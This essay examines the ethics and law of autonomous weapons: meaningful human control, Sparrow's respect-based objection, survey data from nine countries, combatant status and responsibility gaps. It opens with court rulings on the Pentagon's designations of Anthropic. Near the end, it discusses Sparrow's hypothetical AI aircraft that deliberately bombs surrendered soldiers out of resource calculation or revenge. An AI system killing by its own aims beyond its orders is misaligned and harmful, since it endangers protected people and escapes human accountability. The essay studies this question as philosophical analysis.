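Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals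 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic made this request on 13 October. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The case is about whether a supplier can impose limits that the government has not imposed on itself. Neither decision settles whether the military may use autonomous weapons.

### The case for meaningful human control

People who want a binding requirement for meaningful human control usually give two different reasons, which support different rules.

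One reason is that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, as ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns. Without knowing this, they can't judge whether an attack is lawful or worth the harm. This argument supports limits on area, time and type of target, and it is much stronger against a drone that hunts for trucks near a city than against a gun like Phalanx.

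The other reason is that a machine shouldn't select a human being to die, however accurate it is. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This would justify a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross and the UN want. But using ordinary weapons doesn't respect anyone's humanity either. An artillery barrage kills a soldier because he is in a certain square on a map, and nobody weighs his life in particular. Defenders of the ban can reply that somebody decided to kill the people in that square. But somebody also decides to send an autonomous weapon to a particular area, so defenders have to explain why it matters so much that a person choose the individual, when armies have never had to do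 that.

"Meaningful" is also hard to define. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave one of the most precise accounts in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. The system must respond both to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. It must also be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person who understands both its abilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

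An operator who approves a target in 20 seconds without understanding the software would fail the second condition. A commander who sends an off-the-loop weapon into a well-understood area could meet both conditions. On this account, approving each strike is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

### Permissible without control?

The philosopher Nathan Wood, Lundgren's co-author on the definitions paper, goes further and argues that off-the-loop weapons can be permissible even without meaningful human control. His conclusion is easiest to accept when control wouldn't change who dies. Suppose a commander may lawfully use an artillery barrage to destroy an armoured column crossing an empty desert. She also has a munition that searches a small area for ten minutes, reliably recognises tanks and can't be recalled. It would be strange to forbid this munition but allow the barrage,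 which is less accurate and can't be recalled either. If control matters because it prevents wrongful deaths, she doesn't need it where something else prevents them just as well.

One can object that the barrage goes where she aimed it, while the munition could find something she didn't expect. The small area and short search nearly remove this difference in the desert case, but not in a village or on a road that refugees might use.

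The desert example refutes the claim that every strike without meaningful human control is wrong, but it doesn't show that the law should allow such strikes. Laws have to work for commanders who are tired, under fire and too optimistic about how empty an area is. A speed limit can likewise be justified even though some drivers could safely exceed it. How strict the rule should be depends on how often commanders would misjudge the area, and there is almost no evidence on that yet.

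Hepworth and colleagues propose a compromise for robots, a mission-command model in which people would exercise authority mainly through the orders they give beforehand and less through control during the strike. This suits battlefields where communications are jammed, but it depends heavily on how good the orders are.

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the original order still allows the drones to hunt them one by one. A lieutenant in the same position would ask why the brigade wanted the formation destroyed. If the aim was to stop an attack, the tanks' scattering may have ended it, and the lieutenant might hold fire or try to report back. Software will do this only if somebody foresaw the situation and wrote a rule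 for it, or if it can interpret a commander's purpose much more reliably than any software has been shown to in combat.

For current weapons, orders given in advance would therefore have to consist mostly of hard limits: a boundary, an expiry time, a narrow list of targets, and an instruction not to attack when the scene doesn't match the order. The Red Cross wants similar limits, but it also wants someone to be able to intervene, and orders given in advance can't make that possible once an enemy has jammed the communications link.

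## Is an autonomous weapon an instrument or a medium of human action?

A commander who gives all her orders beforehand may learn only afterwards whom her weapon killed. On one view, she killed them herself using an unusual weapon. On another view, the weapon comes between her and the people killed in a way that a rifle doesn't, and this is wrong even if they were all lawful targets.

An instrument is something a person uses for a purpose, and the act done with it is the user's own. When a cook slices bread with a knife, the slicing is the cook's act. A medium carries one person's conduct or attitude to another, and it may change what it carries or fail to deliver it. A telephone line is a medium, and so is an interpreter, who may soften an insult.

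The same object can be both. Suppose a manager dismisses an employee by text message. The message is her instrument because she, not the phone, is responsible for dismissing him. It is also a medium because it conveys her attitude, and he may reasonably take a text message as a sign of contempt. "Instrument" concerns whose act it was, while "medium" concerns what reached the other person. If software on the phone turns her kind draft into a curt one, she has still dismissed him, but the curtness came from the software.

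*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) describes software that acts as an intermediary, conveying information or action from one person to another. Some intermediaries are "passive conduits", but Lazar focuses on those that monitor and reshape the relations they carry, as a dating app does when it matches its users. His examples are mostly civilian, such as search engines, social networks and the software that monitors warehouse workers. His account does not easily cover an air strike, because he defines social relations as stable patterns of communication and interaction. But the distinction between passive and active conduits also applies to weapons.

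"Instrument" and "medium" are convenient names for a contrast that the philosopher Robert Sparrow draws in other words, not an established pair of terms in the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow asks whether such a weapon is a "tool" with which one person kills another, and whether it disturbs the "transmission" of the first person's intention.

### What Nagel demands of someone who kills

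Sparrow concedes that under the sea, in the air and among tanks in a cleared area, machines may be able to tell military objects from civilian ones very reliably, perhaps more reliably than people can. (He is much less hopeful about towns, and about recognising a crew that can no longer fight.) His objection therefore has to hold even for a weapon that hits only the targets it should.

He is also considering a narrower class of weapons than the Pentagon does. He adds to the usual test that the weapon must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He means this to exclude Phalanx. It probably excludes the Harpy too, since its users know which radar signals it will respond to.

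The objection comes from "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that some acts in war are wrong however much good they would do, because of what we owe the person they are done to. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, quotes his starting point, that war and aggression are "relations between persons". From this Nagel derived the principle that whatever we deliberately do to someone else must address that person "as a subject" and show "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation".

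On this view, hostility has to respond to something about its target. A soldier who shoots at a man firing a machine gun is responding to what the man is doing. Threatening the gunner's children might stop him firing just as quickly, but the soldier would only be using the children to influence the gunner, and nothing about them makes them a proper target.

Sparrow thinks this explains why attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. An attacker who asks whether a person might have a right not to be attacked acknowledges that person's humanity, even if the answer is no. Sparrow argues that this relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous weapon attacks, because nobody decides whether that particular target should live or die.

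The complaint doesn't depend on how much the victim suffers or on whether the weapon makes mistakes, so better software would not resolve it, though it would resolve Anthropic's objection that today's models are too unreliable for the job.

### Who does the killing?

Sparrow's objection works only if the robot does the killing, a difficulty he recognizes when he asks whether we should speak of "killer robots" or "robots for killing". If the robot is a tool, the officer who releases it kills with it, and the relationship Nagel requires holds between her and the people she kills. She still makes the decision, but earlier and in more general terms.

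Someone who launches an autonomous weapon might seem unable to respect the people it kills, because she doesn't know who they are. Sparrow replies that an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away almost certainly doesn't know whom he is about to kill either. In his case there are at least particular people at the coordinates, and somebody could in principle find out their names. When an autonomous weapon is launched, there may not yet be any fact about whom it will kill. But that is also true of a mine, which kills whoever triggers it. Sparrow concludes that if people who use missiles and mines can respect those they kill, neither the launcher's ignorance nor the open question of who will die prevents her from doing the same.

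Sparrow notes that many people are uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and perhaps especially about mines, so comparing autonomous weapons with these older weapons might count against the older ones instead of justifying the newer ones. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they harm civilians.

The comparison with mines also establishes less than it seems to. It can show that an officer who releases an autonomous weapon is the one who kills, but not that she respects the people it kills. Suppose a homeowner rigs a shotgun to the door of an empty house. If the gun kills somebody, he killed them, despite the delay and his not knowing who would open the door. The shotgun is a good instrument of his action. It is a very poor medium, though, because it responds in the same way to a burglar, a lost child and a firefighter, so it would be strange to say that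 it shows an attitude to the victim.

Sparrow isn't entirely comfortable with treating the weapon as a tool either. The more its advocates praise its ability to make complex decisions without an operator, the harder he finds it to believe that the weapon connects killer and killed directly enough. Even a machine that falls well short of being a moral agent might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to interfere with transmitting the killer's intention. But he doesn't press the point, because he suspects that it depends on a richer idea of autonomy than the one he started with. He also accepts that at least some planned weapons have no agency, and says that these arguably transmit the intentions of the people who command them.

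He may have given this up too quickly, because interference doesn't require agency. The software that made the manager's message curt had no agency, but it still changed what the employee received.

### An insult by convention

If the robot is only a tool, Sparrow falls back on the argument that what counts as respectful treatment depends partly on what people take it to mean. His best example is the mutilation of corpses, which causes the dead no suffering but is still a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Ideas about what counts as mutilation vary and may change over time, but the duty to treat the enemy's dead with respect is much more stable. Similarly, he argues, most people today would understand sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person "like vermin". On this view, an officer who sends one does have a relationship with her victims, but a disrespectful one.

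Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a man killed by a Hellfire missile dies the same death whether a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a crewed helicopter fired it. Sparrow answers that if the robot is the officer's means of killing, then it is her weapon, and she launches the robot, not just the missile. This seems right, because defenders can't count the robot as part of her weapon when they explain who did the killing and then leave it out when they describe how she did it. The manager could likewise say that she would have used the same words in person, but the employee objected to receiving them by text message.

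Sparrow admits that resting the case against these weapons on convention makes it "(much) weaker" than critics would like, though he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty. He compares the campaign for a ban with earlier campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions, which many people once regarded as legitimate. He is also not persuaded that we should wait and see how the weapons perform, because he objects to using them at all, not to their effects.

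The argument works only if the revulsion is real and widespread. Sparrow's evidence was a 2013 opinion survey in which 39 percent of respondents strongly opposed such weapons and 16 percent somewhat opposed them. But people can oppose a weapon for many reasons, including distrust of its software or of the government that would use it. In a 2021 survey published by Human Rights Watch, opponents were asked for their reasons. About 61 percent of respondents opposed the weapons, and two-thirds of those, or roughly 40 percent of everyone asked, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. That is a large minority, but far fewer people dissent from a convention like the one against mutilating the dead.

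### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides a better test. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents said how far they agreed with several general statements about autonomous weapons and rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The most independent of these was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

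All answers were on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average answer for each of two statements and two uses, with countries ordered by their support for the autonomous system.

| Country | "Machines should never decide about life and death without human control" | "Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable" | Autonomous defence system: how appropriate? | AI that identifies targets for air strikes: how appropriate? |
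|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 | 4.67 |
| **Germany** | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 | 4.92 |
| **Finland** | 6.12 | 5.43 | 4.22 | 4.93 |
| **United States** | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 | 4.85 |
| **France** | 6.12 | 5.39 | 4.42 | 5.03 |
| **Italy** | 6.14 | 5.73 | 4.65 | 5.04 |
| **Spain** | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 | 5.22 |
| **China** | 5.49 | 4.98 | 4.98 | 5.41 |
| **Taiwan** | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.38 |

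The general statements look like good news for Sparrow. People in every country agree, mostly strongly, that machines should never make these decisions alone. But they don't apply the principle very firmly to a system that does exactly that. Spaniards and Italians were the most inclined to call lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable, and on average they still found the autonomous defence system more appropriate than not. Only the British average is on the disapproving side. (Jungherr and colleagues give the middle of the scale as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4, and their own remark that Britain falls below the middle is true only of 4.)

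The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but nowhere did the average come close to outright rejection. These numbers suggest unease, but they should be much lower if most people thought that being killed by an unsupervised machine meant dying like vermin. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. In Britain and the United States, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was nearly two points on this question, which suggests a divided public more than a shared understanding of what the weapon means.

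The survey may be a somewhat unfair test of Sparrow's view, though. "Defence system" and "enemy units" could make people think of a gun that shoots at missiles or vehicles, and Jungherr and colleagues expect more principled opposition to an attacking weapon. Respondents could also decline to judge, and the share who did so for all six uses ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to do this, so the averages probably overstate approval a little. On the other hand, all three statements measuring principled opposition were worded against the weapons, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement would look like opponents.

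More worrying for Sparrow, approval of the autonomous system seems to depend more on optimism about AI than on opposition in principle. Jungherr and colleagues estimated that, with respondents' other views held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in opposition in principle went with a rating only 0.17 points lower, while the same increase in optimism about AI's benefits to society went with a rating 0.74 points higher. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show that people's opinions of the weapons will change as they come to like AI more. But if their opinions do change this way, the convention that Sparrow relies on could fade because people had good experiences with chatbots, without any change in the weapons or in how armies use them.

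None of the survey questions were about respect. A direct test would be to ask people whether being killed by an autonomous drone is more degrading than being killed by an artillery shell. The respondents would need to be people who face that prospect, because an insult depends on what the person receiving it understands. The survey did not cover Ukraine or Russia.

### Do older weapons carry any more respect?

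In *Robots and Respect*, a reply to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves (2016) call the moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They argue that if autonomous weapons fail to transmit respect for the enemy, or transmit disrespect, then so do weapons that armies already consider acceptable. A critic could accept this and condemn cruise missiles too, but would then be objecting to much of modern warfare rather than to autonomy.

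Jenkins and Purves also consider a case in which an army may permissibly send soldiers into a town, but could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons instead. They think sending the weapons would be consistent with any intuitive understanding of respect. They also consider it quite likely that machines will become good enough to kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. They point to AlphaGo and to Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, which beat people at tasks once thought to need human understanding, whether or not the machines understand anything.

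Neither philosopher favors these weapons. In 2015, they and their colleague Bradley Strawser had argued against them on the different ground that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. As Madock recounts it, the three compared an autonomous weapon to two soldiers fighting in a just war. One obeys every rule but kills out of racial hatred, and the other feels nothing about killing. They thought it would be wrong to send either soldier.

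The racist soldier is also a problem for the view that a weapon is acceptable as long as it faithfully transmits its user's attitude. His rifle is a perfect medium for his attitude, but that attitude is contempt, so the killing is still disrespectful.

The comparison with accepted weapons is convincing against the claim that an officer can't respect people she doesn't know. It is less effective against the argument from convention, because conventions can treat two things differently without any deeper difference between them. A text message and a letter can contain the same words, and the employee may still find one of them more insulting. Even if the missile and the robot are alike, a reply to Sparrow on this point must also show that people see them as alike or that people shouldn't treat them differently. The survey gives only partial support to the claim that people see them as alike.

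Sparrow had already considered an argument much like the one about civilians, that people in a war zone might prefer to face autonomous weapons rather than badly trained and heavily armed 19-year-olds. He accepts that this preference could be rational but denies that it justifies anything, because the army offering the choice is also the one threatening them. His reply answers the claim that civilians have consented, but not the simpler point that fewer of them would die.

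His rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), concedes more on that point. He wants to keep the old category of weapons that are evil in themselves, but he rejects the usual shortcut of saying that such weapons can never distinguish soldiers from civilians. He points out that even anti-personnel mines can do so if an army marks and fences the minefield. But he accepts that only the most hard-line moralist would refuse to use an evil weapon however many lives were at stake. He suggests instead that using one would be "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives".

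On this formula, a commander might be right to release an autonomous weapon to save a village but would still have wronged the soldiers it killed. The two sides would then have much less to disagree about in any particular battle. The wrong still matters for treaties, since states may want to keep a weapon out of their arsenals if even its best uses involve one. But they would have to weigh that wrong against the lives the weapon could save, and Nagel's principle was supposed to limit that kind of calculation.

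### A war in which only robots fight

Madock tries to refute the whole approach with a thought experiment. Two countries agree to settle a war by sending only autonomous weapons into a zone without civilians. Nobody dies, and both countries accept the result. Madock argues that such a war must be permissible, as long as it doesn't bring a tyrant to power or cause some other injustice. On his reading, however, Sparrow would have to forbid it, because the robots can't respect the combatants they face. Madock concludes that Sparrow has identified a regrettable feature of autonomous weapons, but not the one that makes deploying them right or wrong. He thinks human suffering and death matter most.

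This misses Nagel's principle, which concerns what people do to other people. In Madock's war there are no people on the battlefield to disrespect. He gets his contradiction by treating the enemy's robots as combatants who are owed respect, and neither Nagel nor Sparrow has to claim that they are.

The thought experiment is more damaging to the treaty Sparrow wants, which would prohibit autonomous weapons as a class. A Ukrainian interceptor that rams an uncrewed Shahed disrespects nobody, even if it found the Shahed by itself, so the argument from respect supports a ban only on autonomous attacks that kill people. Such a ban would cover attacks on crewed tanks and ships, making it stricter than the Red Cross's proposal, which would forbid autonomous weapons to target people but let them attack some military objects.

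Madock wants critics of autonomous weapons to search harder for what is wrong with the weapons. He isn't recommending a robot war, which he calls a fanciful proposal.

### A missile, a drone and a list of names

It makes no difference whether a homing missile is called an instrument or a medium. The pilot chose the target aircraft, so the attack is his, and the missile carries it to the crew he intended. If the missile follows a flare instead, it fails as both an instrument and a medium because the attack doesn't reach that crew.

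A drone that searches an area alone can fit one label without fitting the other. Suppose a commander sends one to attack enemy soldiers in a wood. Its software was trained on thousands of images to recognise soldiers, but it learned to look for an upright figure holding something long. It kills a farmer carrying a spade. The commander released the drone, so the killing is her act, just as a shooting by a shotgun trap is the act of the homeowner who set it. But her hostility was towards soldiers, and the drone attacked the farmer because of the shape of his spade, which was nobody's reason for killing him.

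Jenkins and Purves compare drones with accepted weapons, but they omit a difference between a drone and an artillery shell. The two may be equally impersonal, but only the drone applies a test that its user may not know. A shell kills a man because he is standing where it lands, and the gunners know that it works this way. Sparrow hints at this difference by requiring, in the definition, some uncertainty about why the weapon attacks what it does.

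This problem doesn't affect all autonomous weapons equally. The Harpy compares radar signals with a stored list, so its users can know its test about as well as gunners know theirs. By this measure, the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, is closer to a passive conduit than a new drone with learned software. An army could also reduce the problem by finding out what its software responds to. If the man in the wood had been a soldier with a rifle, the faulty test would have given the right answer and nobody would have noticed the fault. Madock would presumably see nothing to regret in that case beyond the death itself. Someone who accepts Nagel's principle might still think the soldier was owed a better reason.

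A medium can also carry a response back to the attacker. A pilot watching through a drone's camera can call off the attack when a soldier raises his hands, and Ukraine's instructions for surrendering to a drone rely on this. Nagel's principle, as Sparrow quotes it, also requires that the target be able to recognise the attacker's attitude and identify himself as its object. A soldier whom nobody can see or hear is hardly in a relationship with his attacker. A drone that spends an hour searching for targets without a link to its operator leaves the soldier with nobody to surrender to, unless its software can recognise a surrender. A shell in flight can't relay a surrender either, but it lands within a minute or two, and its gunners often have an observer who can tell them to stop.

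The question of whether a weapon is an instrument or a medium is less useful for deaths that nobody intended, because Nagel's principle covers only what people do to one another intentionally. If the drone in Zaporizhzhia was heading for a propane tank, the ordinary rules about risk to civilians apply to the three people it killed, and Nagel's principle doesn't directly apply.

Target-proposing software such as Lavender doesn't strike anyone. As an instrument, it resembles binoculars, since an officer uses it to find a man and then kills him with a bomb. It is also an active medium, because it presents someone the officer has never seen as a score. Lazar's idea of an intermediary that reshapes what it conveys fits this software better than it fits the drone, even though a person approves every strike.

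Nagel's principle also has the uncomfortable implication that an off-the-loop attack may show more respect than an in-the-loop approval, if respect means attending to the person. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male hasn't considered what the man did to become a target. A commander who studies an armoured column in an empty desert before releasing a munition she can't recall has thought much harder about the people she is about to kill.

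Popular convention supports the opposite view. In all nine countries, people found it more appropriate for AI to identify targets for air strikes than for an autonomous system to destroy enemy units. They seem to care most about whether a human takes the final step, while Nagel's principle is about how the attacker regards the victim. Sparrow uses both ideas against autonomous weapons, where they mostly lead to the same conclusion. They lead to different conclusions about software that proposes targets, so a critic who relies on respect has to say which matters more. If the attacker's regard for the victim matters more, a ban on weapons that fire without approval would not prevent some of the least respectful killing.

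Calling the drone an instrument or a medium doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the death of the farmer with the spade. Calling it the commander's instrument implies that she killed him, but she may not deserve the blame if nobody could have told her what the software had learned.

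## Can a machine be a combatant, and who answers for what it does?

Ten quadcopters reportedly hunted for targets near Chasiv Yar and may have hit people. Suppose they had also killed a civilian who had come back to fetch clothes from his house and a Russian soldier who had thrown away his rifle and was standing with his hands up. Nobody received video from the drones or could call them back, so no person would have seen either man before he died.

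If the drones were instruments, somebody used them to kill both men, and the only remaining question is how much blame that person deserves. A more radical answer is that such a machine is a participant that acts in war in its own right, as a soldier does. The people who launched it might then be no more to blame for its crimes than a general is for a disobedient private's.

### Between a weapon and a soldier

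The law of war has one set of rules for weapons and another for the people who fight. Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, argues that autonomous weapons fit neither. Weapons from the arrow to the ballistic missile have been inert tools that people directed, and he thinks a machine that helps decide whether to use force is different. He adds that many of these machines are platforms that carry and launch other weapons, so they don't injure anyone directly. They can't be combatants either, because the protections that come with that status imply that it is for human beings.

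The point about platforms matters for legal review. Liu cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who said that American military lawyers approved the Predator drone for surveillance and later decided that a Predator armed with Hellfire missiles needed no new review, because they had already approved each part separately. They should have reviewed the combination as a whole, since it could do things that neither part could do alone. But being a platform doesn't make an armed drone partly a combatant. A crewed bomber is also a platform, and nobody thinks the aircraft is partly a combatant. Some drones aren't platforms, because they explode on their targets.

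Liu also raises a puzzle about surrender, which is an arrangement between enemy combatants. Nobody can surrender to a rifle, yet Iraqi soldiers effectively surrendered to a remotely controlled American drone in the 1991 Gulf War. That case is easy to explain, because the Iraqis were surrendering through the drone to its operators. The man with his hands up near Chasiv Yar has nobody to surrender to. This is a serious defect in the weapon, but it doesn't make the weapon a combatant. Liu stops short of classifying machines as combatants because the legal consequences would be profound.

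### What each comparison would mean in law

The legal scholar Crootof (2018) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* that classifying a machine as a weapon or a combatant can decide a case before anyone looks at the facts. A weapon is generally lawful if somebody could use it lawfully, while a combatant has to behave lawfully. The quadcopters apparently couldn't tell a civilian from a soldier, so they would be unfit to serve as combatants. They might still be legal as weapons, since a commander could send them somewhere with no civilians.

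Crootof notices that people on both sides of the debate switch between treating killer robots as soldiers and treating them as weapons when it suits them, and admits that she has done it too. Campaigners for a ban complain that the robots can't show mercy, as if they were soldiers, and then cite the successful ban on blinding lasers. Their opponents say that armies can use the robots lawfully, like any other weapon, and then praise them for never getting tired or angry.

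If the drones are weapons, their owner must review them for legality before using them. This is difficult when a weapon's behaviour depends on its surroundings, because good results in a desert are weak evidence of how it will behave in a town. A weapon that keeps learning in the field may also start behaving in ways the reviewers never approved. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon could never pass a review, but Crootof suggests short deployments, regular checks and resets, or a ban on learning in the field for targeting. The main difficulty in holding someone responsible for a bad strike is that war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. Someone who launched an approved weapon that unexpectedly destroyed a hospital would probably not be guilty of any crime.

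Armies control combatants through training and punishment. Training in the law of war assumes that recruits already have common sense and basic morality, which software lacks unless someone has managed to build them in. Punishment has no effect on a quadcopter. A commander can be liable for her subordinates' crimes only if she knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Extending this rule to killings she couldn't foresee would mean punishing her when she isn't guilty, which Crootof thinks would be unjust.

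Like autonomous weapons, child soldiers act unpredictably, and they may be too young to be guilty of a war crime. Someone is always responsible, though, because using child soldiers is itself a crime, and Crootof argues that the commander should therefore be liable for what the children do. The law bans their use mainly to protect children, a reason that doesn't apply to drones. But if a treaty banned a type of autonomous attack, prosecutors could similarly charge a commander with launching it, without having to prove that she controlled what the weapon did next.

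Crootof finds animals the closest match. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to carry explosives under German tanks, but used its own diesel tanks for the training. In battle, the dogs followed the smell they knew to Soviet tanks. Drone software that has learned to recognise soldiers by the long objects they carry makes the same kind of mistake. But there is almost no law on animals in war to apply to machines. Medieval courts tried animals, and more than once condemned pigs for killing infants, but a modern court would look for a human owner.

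She concludes that none of the four comparisons is good enough and that states need new rules. All four comparisons also imply a single physical body, but an autonomous weapon might be a network of sensors and launchers, or a piece of malware.

New rules don't require a new category, however. The duties to verify targets, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians fall on people, and they still do if the drone is classified as a weapon. Classifying it as a combatant would let commanders blame a machine that no court can punish. Many of these weapons also differ from soldiers because a crew can switch them to a mode in which a person approves every shot.

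The American military lawyer Charles Dunlap goes further and argues that strict adherence to existing law is the best way to regulate any weapon. Crootof's position is more convincing for weapons that learn and for victims who can't get compensation. But her main remedies, clearer standards for reviews and liability for states, would add to the law of weapons and could leave the category of weapon unchanged.

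### What a machine would need in order to be guilty

A machine without the legal status of a combatant could still be a participant in the moral sense, but only if it were what philosophers call a moral agent, someone we can expect to act rightly and can blame for acting wrongly. A moral agent must be able to weigh reasons, reflect on its own reasons and act on the result. Small children can't do this well enough, so we don't blame them the way we blame adults.

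Moral agency may not require a human body or feelings. People blame states for wars and companies for oil spills, and some philosophers think this blame is justified. A government has procedures for gathering information, debating and revising its decisions, and it can adopt a policy that none of its members would have chosen alone. If a state can be a moral agent without being conscious, then a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't prove that it can't be one.

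Today's weapons fail for a different reason, which is that their aims aren't their own. The quadcopters applied a test their developers had given them. They could not reconsider an attack on a man with raised hands, just as a Phalanx gun cannot reconsider whether to defend its ship. To be a moral agent, a machine would have to examine the goals it started with, reject some of them for reasons of its own and act accordingly. Learning to recognise trucks more accurately falls far short of this. An army probably wouldn't want such a machine either, since a weapon that can refuse a wrongful order may also refuse a lawful one.

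People may not be good at telling when a machine has reached this point. An American colonel reportedly stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot that was still crawling on its one remaining leg, because he found the test inhumane. He reacted as if the robot could suffer. If an experienced officer can make that mistake about a simple machine, others could mistakenly think a much more sophisticated one can be guilty.

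### Lifting a piano and storming a trench

The philosopher Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, uses an account of joint action to test whether robots that work alongside soldiers are participants in what the soldiers do. Two men who lift a piano onto a truck are acting jointly, since each lifts his end because the other is lifting his, both want the piano on the truck, and both know all this. Two soldiers who happen to fire at the same drone, when either could destroy it alone, share a goal but aren't acting jointly.

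A robot could help a man move a piano by taking one end and adjusting to his movements. Miller calls this a "joint doing", because the man has a goal while the robot has only a programmed function. The difference matters more in an army than in moving a piano, because a soldier's role comes with moral duties that he has to understand as duties. An officer has authority over a soldier, who can recognise and refuse an unlawful order, but only control over a robot.

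Military aims also need constant interpretation. Miller's example is the Allied aim of winning the Second World War, which didn't specify whether to drop atomic bombs on Japan. Political leaders, commanders, scientists and aircrews all helped work out what the aim meant in practice. On his account, a robot can be a means to such an aim but can't help decide what the aim is. When an MQ-28 shot down a target drone in Australia, the crews who tracked the target and authorised the shot were acting jointly, but the MQ-28 did its part without an aim of its own.

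Miller limits his claims to existing robots. His claim that they can't recognise moral considerations looks less secure than it once did, because language models can now discuss the rights of prisoners in detail. He can still rely on his other claim, that robots don't care about anything. A robot may comply with a rule against killing prisoners, but its reason can't be that killing them is wrong. A prisoner might reasonably prefer a robot that always spares him to a soldier who understands the rule and breaks it. But nobody can sensibly reproach the robot if it fails, so Miller seems right to class it as an instrument.

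### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow argued that if the machine itself can't be guilty, there might be nobody to hold responsible for what it does. Writers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine's choice came between human decisions and the result. Sparrow starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe this to the enemy as a minimum of respect, and that the dead soldiers' families are entitled to know who decided and why. The principle also matters in practice, because nobody can enforce the laws of war without identifying the people they bind.

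Sparrow then imagines an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that, without malfunctioning, deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have surrendered. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed.

When a machine attacks the wrong target, the programmers are to blame if they were careless, but they may have warned the army that this could happen. If the machine learns from experience, they also can't predict or control its later choices, much as parents can't once their children have left home. The obvious alternative is to blame the commander, because an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because punishing the officer becomes less fair as more of the choice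 belongs to the machine.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, imprison it or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that none of this is punishment unless the machine suffers in a way that could move people to pity. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person at risk. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their potential victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

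Sparrow's well-known argument that no one can be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does applies only to machines that are too independent for anyone to control but not developed enough to be guilty themselves. He compares these machines to child soldiers. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The quadcopters belong in this group, because their software did not recognize surrender and did not act on reasons of its own.

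In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) use that comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted children and armed them, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the people they killed. Likewise, someone who gives a learner driver the keys and then stays at home can't blame a crash on the learner's inexperience. Handing a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent. This answer is convincing where people knew, or should have known, that the machine might kill wrongly, but it doesn't cover a failure that nobody had reason to expect.

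### How much risk is acceptable?

For those failures, Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges. Suppose an engineer builds a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is to blame. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps it away, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have cost money that was better spent elsewhere.

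A government could similarly set a standard for how reliably a weapon must avoid people it shouldn't kill. Engineers would have to meet the standard, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it assumed. If both did and the weapon still killed a civilian, the death would be tragic, but nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller think it could even be permissible to use a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

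The civilians never agreed to this risk, so it needs a justification. Simpson and Müller adapt an example in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death and a government can choose among several policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| **E** | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| **F** | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
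| **G** | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

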